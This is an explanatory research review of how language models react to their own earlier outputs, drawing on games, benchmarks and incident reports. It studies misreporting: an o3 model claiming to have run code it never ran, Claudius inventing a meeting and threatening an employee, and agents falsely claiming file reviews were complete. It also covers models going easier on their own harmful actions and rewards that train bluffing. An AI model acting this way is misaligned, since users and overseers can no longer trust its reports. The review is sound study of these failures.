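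Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that scores were on average 39 percent lower when a request was split across several messages than when it came in one. They ran each conversation ten times and found that the models had mostly become less reliable. Scores in the best runs fell by 16 percent, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. Splitting a request into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

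They also tried repeating the user's information, with these average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the request arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece at a time, with earlier pieces repeated each turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

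In both the second and fourth rows, the last message contains everything the model needs, so missing information can't explain why GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when a conversation came first. Laban and colleagues found that models answered too soon, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own wrong answers. This resembles the menu conversation, in which the model gives its own guess more weight than the customer's correction.

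Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Reasoning could help with the bookkeeping because the model could recalculate the total from words it had already seen, but reasoning in the first turn can't reveal how fast Jay's snowballs melt. Reasoning models' answers were also 33 percent longer, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to misunderstanding the user rather than to a lack of ability, and proposes a second model that rewrites vague messages as explicit instructions. The two explanations are compatible, since a misunderstanding can cause the first error and the history can then preserve it. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, describe an assistant that reads "not before 6 p.m." as a request for a flight before six. Every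 flight it then suggests is wrong, however well it handles the later messages. Their method estimates which earlier interpretation ruled out what the user wanted, then checks or removes it. After a failed suggestion, it needed 46 to 79 percent fewer extra turns than the best alternative.

Newer models still have the problem, though to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss shrank from 39 to 33 percent in a retest by Laban's team, and that some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. *The Cost of Conversation* measured how often models repeated their earlier answer about a video after new clues contradicted it. Fourteen open models did so 29 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 15 to 29 percent for four leading commercial models.

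The newest models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) had models write code for working 3D scenes. GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.1 running in the Claude Code tool, scored about a fifth as much on 13-step scenes as on short ones, although GPT-6 Astra's score dropped much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex tool. Longer scenes are also harder, so these scores can't show how much of the decline comes from the models' own mistakes. Measuring that would take a test with planted errors, like the one with the running total.

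### Drift of character in long chats

If a history full of mistakes can make a model careless, a long conversation might also change its character. When a model gradually moves away from its intended character, researchers call it *persona drift*. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, an older open model, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), one proposed cause is that the model attends less to its opening instructions as the conversation gets longer.

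*The Assistant Axis* used the internal direction it identified to measure how close three open models stayed to the Assistant in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close when helping with code or writing, but moved much further away when the user discussed emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged suicidal thoughts in a simulated user in distress. Keeping activity along this direction within its normal range reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent on role-play prompts designed to get around safety training, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

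Unlike self-conditioning, the drift didn't seem to build on itself. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position, but little of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model that had drifted could therefore return when the user asked for something practical.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, looked for drift in 57 real sessions with AI agents, most of them software work. They copied each session at several points and asked the copy unrelated questions, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model might answer that it has no preferences in a new chat, but answer "Python" after hours of debugging. Another model scored how Assistant-like the answers were, from 0 to 3. Ding and colleagues compared these scores with scores for answers given after meaningless filler of the same length,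 to separate the effect of content from that of length. The error-free histories served the same purpose in the bookkeeping task.

After reading the transcript of one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after reading filler. But Claude had written that transcript, so most of the models were responding to another model's words. The drop appeared early and then shrank slightly, and transcripts of unrelated sessions had about the same effect. The models still answered questions about their identity much as before.

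A transcript can change which agent's behavior a model continues, but the evidence for a feedback loop is much stronger for mistakes than for character. A model answering without reasoning can become less competent because of its own errors. Its character seems to depend more on the kind of text it is reading, which means training has not made that character fully stable, even if the model doesn't keep moving further from it.

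The size of the drift in coding sessions is uncertain. Scores from five families of judging models conflicted on whether the average shift across all 57 sessions was in the direction of drift. It is also debatable whether naming a favourite language departs from the Assistant, because that depends on what the developer intended. A short reminder brought nearly all the models back to Assistant-like answers, but it explicitly stated that they had no aesthetic preferences, which nearly dictated the answer. In a later test of newer models, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.2 points, GPT-6 hardly at all, and Fable 5.1 by an amount in between.

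## Retraining a predictor on its own play in three small games

A predictor that reads a transcript infers who has been acting so far, and it also has to predict who will act next. It can get the second part wrong even when it has made no earlier mistakes. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues call this problem *predictor-policy incoherence*. The model chooses its first move as if an average agent from the training data would make the later ones, when the model will make them itself.

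The example is a card game with three rounds. In each round, the player puts down a diamond or a heart. Playing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. A player who opens with a diamond and later plays a heart always loses. A player who opens with a heart wins with probability 1/2, whatever the later cards are.

A model trained to predict players who choose every card at random would play at random too. To make it play better, the researchers condition it on winning. Each recorded game begins with a token that gives the result, and the software sets this token to "win" before the model plays. The model then chooses each card as often as the players who went on to win chose it.

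Out of 80 random games, 40 open with a diamond, and 10 of those win. The other 40 open with a heart, and 20 of those win. Only 10 of the 30 winning games open with a diamond, so the model opens with one with probability 1/3. That is correct as a prediction about winners, but it is a poor choice. Every winner who opened with a diamond played two more, so the model does too, and it wins every game that it opens this way. It wins only half of the others:

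$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1+\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{2}{3}$$

Random players win 3/8 of their games, so conditioning helps, but the best strategy wins them all.

The model has full information about this game, unlike the two-box game, where it was wrong about a hidden fact about the world, but it is wrong about the player. More recordings of random players would not correct this error, because diamond openings usually end badly when random players make them.

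The more good moves a plan requires, the less often the model starts it. In a ten-round version, only 1 in 512 random players who open with a diamond goes on to win, so the model would open with a diamond in about 1 game in 257. A few skilled players in the data make a large difference. If one player in ten always played diamonds, the model in the three-round game would open with a diamond 49 percent of the time. If a prompt could single out those players, the problem would disappear. Douglas and colleagues suggest this may be partly why language models need careful prompting.

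### Keeping the games the model wins

The remedy is to let the model play, keep the games it wins, and train the next model on those. The first model opens 30 of 90 games with a diamond and wins all 30. It opens the other 60 with a heart and wins 30. The wins are split evenly between the two cards, so the next model opens with each card half the time. Each retraining doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, because a diamond wins twice as often as a heart.

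| Player | Odds of opening with a diamond | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1:1 | 3/8 |
| Model conditioned on winning | 1:2 | 2/3 |
| Retrained once | 1:1 | 3/4 |
| Retrained twice | 2:1 | 5/6 |
| Retrained three times | 4:1 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this works in general. If πₖ is the policy after k rounds, the next one is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a\mid s)\cdot P_{\pi_k}(\text{win}\mid s,a),$$

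where s is the situation and a the action. The policies converge to an optimal one under these assumptions:

- The game has a finite length and a finite number of situations and actions.
- The first policy gives every action some probability in every situation.
- The only reward is a win or a loss at the end.

The proof works backwards from the last move, where the probability of the action that wins most often grows relative to the others by a constant factor each round. Once the last move has settled, the same argument applies to the move before it, and so on back to the opening. Convergence can be slow. If two actions win 60 and 50 percent of the time, the odds on the better one grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, so a tenfold increase takes about thirteen rounds.

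The second assumption matters because retraining can't discover a move that nobody makes. If no recorded player had opened with a diamond, the model would keep opening with hearts. The formula also assumes that each new model fits the winning games exactly, which would take unlimited data. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) had already proved a closely related result for a method that weights each game by its reward, which means keeping only the wins when the only outcomes are wins and losses.

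### When winners were only lucky

The conditioned model in the card game loses only because a heart leads to a coin toss. Suppose a heart opening instead won whenever the second card was also a heart. Random players would win as often as before with each opening, so the conditioned model would still open with a diamond only a third of the time. But it would always follow a heart with a second heart, so it would win every game. In a game without chance, any move that appears in a winning game can be followed by moves that win, and the conditioned model always plays such moves.

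An *outcome-conditioned policy* predicts actions from the situation and a desired result. The Decision Transformer, the kind of model that Douglas and colleagues used, is a well-known example. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied how such policies fail in games of chance. In one of their games, a safe action always earns 1, while a gamble earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. In recordings of random play, a third of the plays that earned 1 were gambles. A model told to earn 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it is trained on.

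Conditioning on a good result removes the unlucky games from view, so the gamble appears to be safe. Paster and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind can reliably reach a goal only if the following holds throughout the data:

$$p(s_t\mid \text{history})=p(s_t\mid \text{history},\ \text{goal reached})$$

The history includes the actions taken so far, and sₜ is the situation that follows. In other words, given that history, knowing that a player reached the goal must not help predict how the world responded to the player's actions.

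Their method, ESPER, groups recorded games by what the player did, ignoring luck, and labels each game with the average score of its group. In the gambling game, the safe action gets the label 1 and the gamble gets −2.5, so a model told to earn 1 always plays safe. The same approach would solve the card game without retraining, since three diamonds average 1 and heart openings average 1/2.

In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER reached the target tile in 81 percent of games, while ordinary conditioning reached it in 57 percent. Giving ordinary conditioning twenty times as much data made no difference. However, ESPER has to learn how the environment responds to actions, and it may fail where those responses are hard to learn.

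Retraining on successful play would also fix the simple gamble. The model would gamble in a fifth of games after one round of retraining and a ninth after two. But this works only because 1 is the best available score. If the game also had a gamble that wins 5 or loses 15 with equal probability, a model told to earn 5 would take it every time, and retraining on the games that earned 5 would never correct this. The assumption that games are only won or lost rules this case out.

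### The padlock and tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested the remedy for self-delusion on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five had a new random one each time. Players flipped one switch per turn until the lock opened. The recorded demonstrators knew all the correct settings, so they never needed more than 15 turns. The model's training data included their moves but not the list of correct settings, so it could learn the ten fixed settings but not the other five.

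The recorded demonstrators never set a switch wrongly, so the model greatly overestimated the chance that its own flips would open the lock. In a smaller version with three unknown switches, it gave success a probability close to 1 after flipping those three in turn, though this tries only four of the eight combinations. The researchers then let the model play, labelled each game by whether the lock had opened, and trained the model further on these games.

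The measure of self-delusion was the KL divergence between the model's probability that the lock would open and the correct probability. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when the two are equal. The divergence fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, an increase that may be due to chance.

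That fits the two-box game, where correcting the model's beliefs didn't help it pick the right box. A player who sets the ten fixed switches correctly and tries five of the 32 remaining combinations would succeed about 16 percent of the time. Better beliefs can help if they lead the model to keep trying new combinations, but here they hardly did. The demonstrations still helped, since a model trained only on random play opened the lock in 0.05 percent of games.

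This remedy only requires the game to draw a new code independently of the model's moves and the lock to respond to those moves. Nobody has to tell the model the code, and unlike factual and counterfactual teaching, the remedy doesn't require a demonstrator who can answer questions.

In the other experiment, the researchers trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They conditioned it on winning, recorded 10,000 games against an opponent who moved at random, trained it on those games, and then repeated the process. A win scored 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. They measured incoherence as the KL divergence between the model's choices when conditioned on winning and its ordinary choices.

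| Model conditioned on winning | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| Retrained once | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| Retrained twice | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores rose, but incoherence fell after the first retraining and rose again after the second. This is consistent with the theorem, under which incoherence only has to disappear in the long run. In the ten-round card game, incoherence would rise from about 0.0015 to 0.059 over seven retrainings before it began to fall, even though the model would win more games after each one. Tic-tac-toe also departs from the theorem's assumptions, because games can end in a draw and each model learned from a limited sample.

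The experiment therefore supports the claim that retraining improves play, but not that it does so by reducing incoherence. The model may instead have learned which moves beat a random opponent.

### What language models expect of themselves

It is hard to check whether a language model makes the mistake seen in the card game, because nobody can calculate the best opening for most of the model's tasks. But researchers can ask a model how it will behave and compare its answer with what it does.

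In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) showed models the exact questions from nine tests, including one of how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees, and asked for forecasts. The models' forecasts about themselves had an average correlation of 0.24 with their behaviour. When the question was about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. So these self-forecasts seem to be mostly forecasts about a typical AI assistant, much as the card-playing model relies on a typical player.

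*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models overestimated the time they needed by a factor of four to seven, predicting minutes for tasks that took seconds. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three newer agents on 222 tasks, and 63 to 83 percent of the forecasts were too high. These overestimates seem to support the idea that models have a human in mind, but Fable 5 was not just giving a human's working time as its own. In a preliminary study, it estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would.

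Models are often overconfident about whether they will succeed, the opposite of what happens in the card game. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. All the models overestimated their chances. Their decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given those estimates, so the bad decisions came mainly from the overestimates.

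An average-agent forecast could produce either error, depending on whose play is in the data. Suppose the recorded card players followed a diamond with two more nine times out of ten, but the model makes so many mistakes that it does so only four times out of ten. The model would then open with a diamond too often, since a heart would give it a better chance. Barkan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it shows why the three-card result shouldn't be taken to predict that language models will be timid.

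### From small games to language models

Douglas and colleagues think reinforcement learning may improve language models partly by reducing self-delusion and incoherence. There is strong evidence that training a model on its own answers helps, but it is less clear why.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares the main methods on competition mathematics, using results from the developers of the Qwen3 models. A small model trained to imitate a teacher's answers scored 55.0 percent. Reinforcement learning, which gives one score to each complete answer, raised this to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades every token, reached 74.4 percent in 1,800 GPU hours. According to Fu, Huang and colleagues, on-policy distillation is increasingly common in training reasoning models and agents.

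Training a model on its own text isn't enough without grading. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a model on its own ungraded answers, the model got worse at following instructions. In theory, this training should change nothing, because the model already predicts its own answers perfectly. But each batch of answers differs slightly from the model's true probabilities, and the small errors may add up. The card game also requires grading, because retraining on all the model's games, won and lost, would leave the odds on a diamond unchanged.

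Reinforcement learning seems to change how a model's moves work as a sequence more than it improves each move. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model before and after such training in the same situations. The trained version chose the better next step in only 46.8 percent of situations in a programming task and 42.8 percent in a grid game. Just after an inserted wrong step, the trained version did better in about two thirds of cases. It also completed more whole tasks if it had enough turns.

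We would expect this pattern if the trained model had become better at following through, because a plan that needs several good moves is worth starting only if the player has the skill and time to finish it. But the study didn't measure incoherence, and learning to recover from mistakes could explain the results equally well. The grid game's scoring also assumed perfect play after each step. The best step can be different for an imperfect player, just as a heart is the better opening for someone who is likely to make a mistake.

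For agents, training only on steps the student wrote can even be worse than imitation. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) separated the choice of who writes the earlier steps from the choice of who writes the current one, which on-policy training usually combines. The teacher was a copy of the student with extra guidance about the task. They tried all four combinations on three models and four kinds of task. Training on the student's earlier steps with the teacher's current step gave the highest success rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Having the student write both gave the lowest in all 12.

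Once a student has half-written a bad command, the teacher may have no good way to finish it. When Gao and colleagues made the teacher continue from half of the student's command, the share of appropriate actions fell from 80 to 56 percent for the smaller Qwen model. The best combination closely resembles DAgger, with the teacher replacing the demonstrator. Fully on-policy examples still helped when they were a small part of a mixture, especially late in training.

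Ordinary on-policy distillation can also fail to correct the mistakes that matter most. *PivotOPD* (2026) replayed each of 72 decisive mistakes in simulated household tasks eight times to see whether agents could recover. Ordinary on-policy distillation improved the recovery rate on 20 of the mistakes, worsened it on 4 and made no difference on 48. The untrained model recovered in 8 percent of the replays, the distilled model in 20 percent, and a model distilled with a focus on decisive mistakes in 73 percent.

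### What the feedback rewards

A teacher model can correct a student's mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose the library trains a small model with a teacher that learned from the clerk's transcripts and has no timetable either. When the student guesses "eight", the teacher treats the guess as an informed clerk's answer and assigns high probability to continuations that assume it is true. On-policy distillation would then pass the teacher's self-delusion on to the student. To remove it, the training has to include whether the answer proved right at the library door.

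That kind of feedback can also make the model behave less like the clerk. If the library retrains its predictor on the answers that turn out to be correct, the model will output "eight" more and more often, until it outputs nothing else. This helps users because the guess is right more often, but the clerk never gave the same answer every night regardless of the facts.

The results are worse when the reward only approximates the library's goal. Suppose an Assistant admits in 80 percent of conversations that it has no timetable, and confidently says "eight" in the rest. Users thank it after 90 percent of the confident answers and 60 percent of the honest ones. If the library retrains it only on conversations that end in thanks, the odds of a confident answer grow by half each time. After ten rounds, the Assistant would bluff in about 94 percent of conversations. The convergence theorem would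 still hold, but for a game in which the reward is the user's thanks.

The theorem also implies that the final policy keeps the original policy's proportions among actions that earn the same reward, so the Assistant would still prefer the clerk's "till eight" to "until 8" if users liked both equally. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports a similar tendency in language models. It compares models trained on new tasks by imitation with models trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. At the same level of success, the models trained by reinforcement learning had stayed closer to the original model and kept more of their other abilities.

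How much a model forgets seems to depend on which answers it learns from. Another model trained to imitate the outputs of the one trained by reinforcement learning forgot just as little. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), models trained on a single batch of their own early answers forgot a great deal, but they forgot less when they produced new answers at the start of each pass through the data. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues got similar benefits without any reward by showing a copy of the model a demonstration and using that copy as the teacher.

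Keeping the retrained model close to the original preserves only the behaviour that the reward doesn't change. If bluffing increases the reward, even the policy closest to the original that achieves that reward will bluff.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found that models trained to act using human feedback became worse at predicting arbitrary documents. They suggest that these models stay coherent over long answers by reusing the same stretches of text whenever they get the same prompt. If so, a model's own later words become easier to predict, which would help it stay coherent but make it worse at predicting what other writers would say.

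Douglas and colleagues also see a possible use for the two failures. A developer might choose training data that leaves a powerful model mistaken about what it can influence or which plans it could carry out, so that it avoids certain dangerous plans. They say that further training on the model's own actions would gradually remove that protection.

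## Chat assistants that report actions they never took

While the padlock model was wrong about what its moves would achieve, a chat assistant can also be wrong about which moves it has made. Before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, the research lab Transluce tested an early version and found that it often described actions it hadn't taken. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number. The model gave a number and said it had run code to check it, though it had no tool for doing so. When the user found that the number wasn't prime, the model said it had made a copying error. In another conversation, it said it had done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro and copied the results into its answer.

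Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025) describe these cases in *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*. They found the first ones by hand, then had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, play a user who tried to draw out similar claims. They used software to sort the transcripts by type of fabrication. False claims of having used a code tool were more common in OpenAI's o-series reasoning models than in its GPT models. Because the simulated users were looking for such claims, the transcripts don't show how often ordinary users encountered them.

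Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack. On 31 March 2025 it reported discussing restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also said it had signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

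Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting with that team that never took place. According to the notes, the team had told Claudius that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius gave staff this explanation and went back to running the shop. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered.

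### How "I ran it" can stand in for a run

People who write "I ran it" have usually run it. The run doesn't appear in their text, so it is a hidden variable for a model trained on that text, like the library clerk's timetable. The model can learn to write "I ran it" without learning to run anything first.

Suppose 30 percent of people who answer coding questions online have run the code. Of those, 80 percent say so, and 2 percent of the others falsely claim to have run it. A predictor trained on their answers will write "I ran it" about 25 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.254), whether or not it can run anything. After writing that sentence, it will continue as though there were about a 94 percent chance (0.24/0.254) that the code had been run. If the user asks which computer it used, the most likely continuation names a computer. Under the intervention formula, the predictor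 would not treat a sentence it wrote itself as evidence that the code had been run.

Self-delusion explains what follows the first false report better than it explains the report itself. Correcting the model's beliefs couldn't improve the first pick in the two-box game, and the first "I ran it" is similar. The claim of a copying slip comes later, when the model has to explain a wrong result from a run it treats as real. Claudius's story grew similarly. Once the conversation mentioned a meeting with Sarah, a contract signed in person was a plausible continuation.

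A real code run and an imaginary one can leave the same visible conversation, so a missing tool call doesn't necessarily reveal that the model ran no code. Forum posts contain no record of code running, even when the writer did run it. The same may be true of o3's training. OpenAI trained o3 with reinforcement learning on chains of thought in which it could use Python and other tools, and the software drops that reasoning from later turns.

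### Rewards, missing reasoning and human characters

Training rewards could produce these false reports even if the model doesn't believe them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI attributes o3's false claims to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. A grader who sees only the answer may prefer "I tested this" to "I couldn't test this". Reinforcement learning would then make the first claim more common, even in a model whose internal activity registers that no test took place.

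Chowdhury and colleagues also suggested that deleting the model's earlier reasoning contributes to these false reports. If a user later asks how the model found a number, the model no longer has the reasoning that produced it and has to guess. Deleting old reasoning may have protected the Qwen3 models from their earlier mistakes in the bookkeeping task, but here it would remove the only record of what happened. The deletion can't explain a false claim made in the same turn as the reasoning.

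The laptop and the blazer suggest a further cause, that humans wrote most of the first-person text in the training data. Claudius's instructions said that it was a digital agent, but this did not prevent the episode. This explanation is compatible with self-delusion because it concerns which speaker's text the model continues, not what that speaker knows, so a model that always writes as software could still invent a tool call.

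Some experiments would help to separate these causes:

- **Self-delusion.** Write "I ran it" or "I didn't run it" into the model's turn and leave everything else unchanged. The planted sentence should affect later answers, but much less if the conversation includes a complete log of the model's actions.
- **Rewards.** Train two copies of a model, one with graders who can see the log and one with graders who can't. The second copy should make more false reports, including in its first answer, when there is nothing false to build on.
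- **Missing reasoning.** Keep the old reasoning in view. False accounts of earlier turns should become rarer.
- **Human characters.** Train the model on text about speakers that are software. Laptops and blazers should disappear, while invented tool calls may remain.

Confessions also provide some evidence against self-delusion as a full explanation. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained to admit its failures. Across five tests for hallucination (false statements presented as fact), the model hallucinated and admitted it 39.2 percent of the time, and hallucinated without admitting it 2.9 percent of the time, so it confessed to about 93 percent of its hallucinations. If the model had taken its inventions for facts, it would have had nothing to confess. However, in 11 percent of cases the model confessed to hallucinations that hadn't occurred,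 and these tests weren't specifically about invented actions.

### Whether a model's own words count as evidence

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of how one mistake leads to another. The researchers wrote three sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often got wrong and then defended with another false statement. For example, a model that has denied that 97 is prime has to invent factors to support its answer. When asked about the false statements separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of them as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87 percent. The models therefore made those mistakes because of what they had already written, not because they lacked the knowledge to avoid them.

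Snowballing also occurs in ordinary factual answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. It was 1.28 times as likely in the smallest Qwen3 model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 2.85 times as likely in the largest, with 8 billion. Some of this arises because models know little about certain topics and get everything about them wrong. Counting only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims lowered the ratios to 1.08 and 1.71. Nobody planted these errors, so difficult stretches within an answer may explain part of the remaining effect. But the pattern agrees with the planted-error tests, in which larger models were more affected by their own mistakes.

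Researchers can also hide a model's first answer from it and ask how confident it is, which they can't do with people. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues did this with Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025). The models were more confident in their first answer, and less willing to change it, when they could see it, as we would expect from self-delusion. But they also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed with them. This is the opposite of the mistake in the menu conversation, and may arise because training rewards assistants for agreeing with users.

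In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared how ten models rated the same action when it appeared in a user's message and when it appeared in the model's own earlier turn. Models tended to rate it as safer or more correct in their own turn. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions planted in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave the leak of a confidential document a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 when the user presented it, and 0 when the leak was the model's own action.

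The favourable ratings went mostly to bad work. In one test, when a user presented the code, a model rated a correct patch above an incorrect one 99 percent of the time. This fell to 92 percent when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 89 percent when the model wrote and rated it in the same turn. Extra reasoning didn't consistently help. Telling the model that it had written the code typically changed its ratings by less than half a point out of ten.

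This supports the idea that models give special weight to their own turns. However, the effect was much weaker, and often absent, when the text in the model's turn came from another model. If a model treated everything in the Assistant's turn as the work of an informed speaker, the real author wouldn't matter. Khullar and colleagues think models somehow recognise their own text. Another possibility is that unfamiliar wording in the Assistant's turn makes a competent author seem less likely. Ratings also shifted in some computer-use tests where the researchers had written the actions in advance, so the effect isn't confined to a model's own text.

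In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) came closest to the bandit calculation by choosing a model's first answer and measuring how the probabilities for its second answer changed. Twenty-two open models played an adult answering survey questions, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong set the first answer to "Yes" in one conversation and "No" in the other. The two conversations differed only in that token, so nothing else could have caused the change.

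In each model, removing one direction in the model's internal activity, shared across topics, left at most 17 percent of the effect. This is a little like dropping the factor for the model's own pull in the bandit, though in two models the removal also changed the answers to questions asked on their own.

A real respondent's first answer is good evidence about the second, because both come from the same opinions. When an experimenter chooses the first answer, it isn't evidence of anyone's opinions, but the models still respond to it. They may also just be keeping their answers consistent, which is reasonable in a conversation. Pre-training doesn't fix how a model uses its earlier answers, because further training changes it. When Armstrong pushed the models' activity along the shared direction, the second answer moved the opposite way for 0 to 21 percent of questions in three base models,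 and for 14 to 49 percent in their instruction-tuned versions.

### False reports of finished work in 2026

Smyth and colleagues gave 12 recent models five jobs that involved reviewing a collection of files, such as a security audit. The files fit in every model's context window. A file counted as opened if the model saw even one line that appeared only in that file. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file unopened. In 52.8 percent of those incomplete runs, the model explicitly claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the gap.

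| Model | Reviews with an unopened file | Of those, claimed to be complete | Of those, didn't mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. The rates in the table apply only to demanding reviews, because simpler file collections didn't reliably produce false claims. Smyth and colleagues also developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models.

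Self-delusion is a poor explanation for most of these reports, because the agent's context contained the record of which files it had opened. Self-delusion also doesn't explain why an agent would leave a gap unmentioned. Rewards explain both the false reports and the omissions more easily, if graders prefer a report that sounds complete. Smyth and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the training tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported. Training would then never have separated finishing the work from claiming to have finished it. They didn't test either explanation.

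Delegation hides some of the record, since an agent that hands files to other agents may see only their reports. When Smyth and colleagues required Claude models to delegate, the models covered more files, but a larger share of the reviews they still left incomplete were misleading. The GPT models misled users in nearly all their incomplete reviews, with or without delegation.

Developers' own tests show large improvements on narrower problems. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results from Anthropic, covers requests that call for a tool the model doesn't have. Claude Mythos Preview invented nothing in 84.8 percent of its responses, compared with 26.0 percent for the earlier Opus 4.6. Older models often wrote out imaginary tool calls and results, while Mythos Preview reported that it lacked the tool. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites figures from Anthropic's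 *System Card* (2026) showing that 4.6 percent of Fable 5's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2 percent of Sonnet 4.6's. This is hard to reconcile with Fable 5's results on file reviews unless honesty depends heavily on the task.

Some recent models still report actions they never took. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists failures from that model's system card, including a case in which the model said it was watching over proposed code changes when it wasn't. Even a correct answer doesn't prove that a model did the work. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), agents sometimes gave correct answers to tasks whose essential tools were missing. In 91 of 100 such cases checked by hand, the agent had called none of the required tools, and it may have memorised the answer from public test data.

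### What made false reports rarer

After the problems with o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4 percent of their incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues had no figures for o3 on the same jobs, so the training may still have reduced false claims.

Clearer records seem to help more. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tests whether a model claims things it didn't observe, such as "the tests pass" after the testing program has crashed. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) varied how visible a tool's failure was. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as account balances with a tool that never returned a usable answer. Under a typical system prompt, 14.10 percent of replies were dishonest, meaning the model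 made up either a value or a reason for withholding one.

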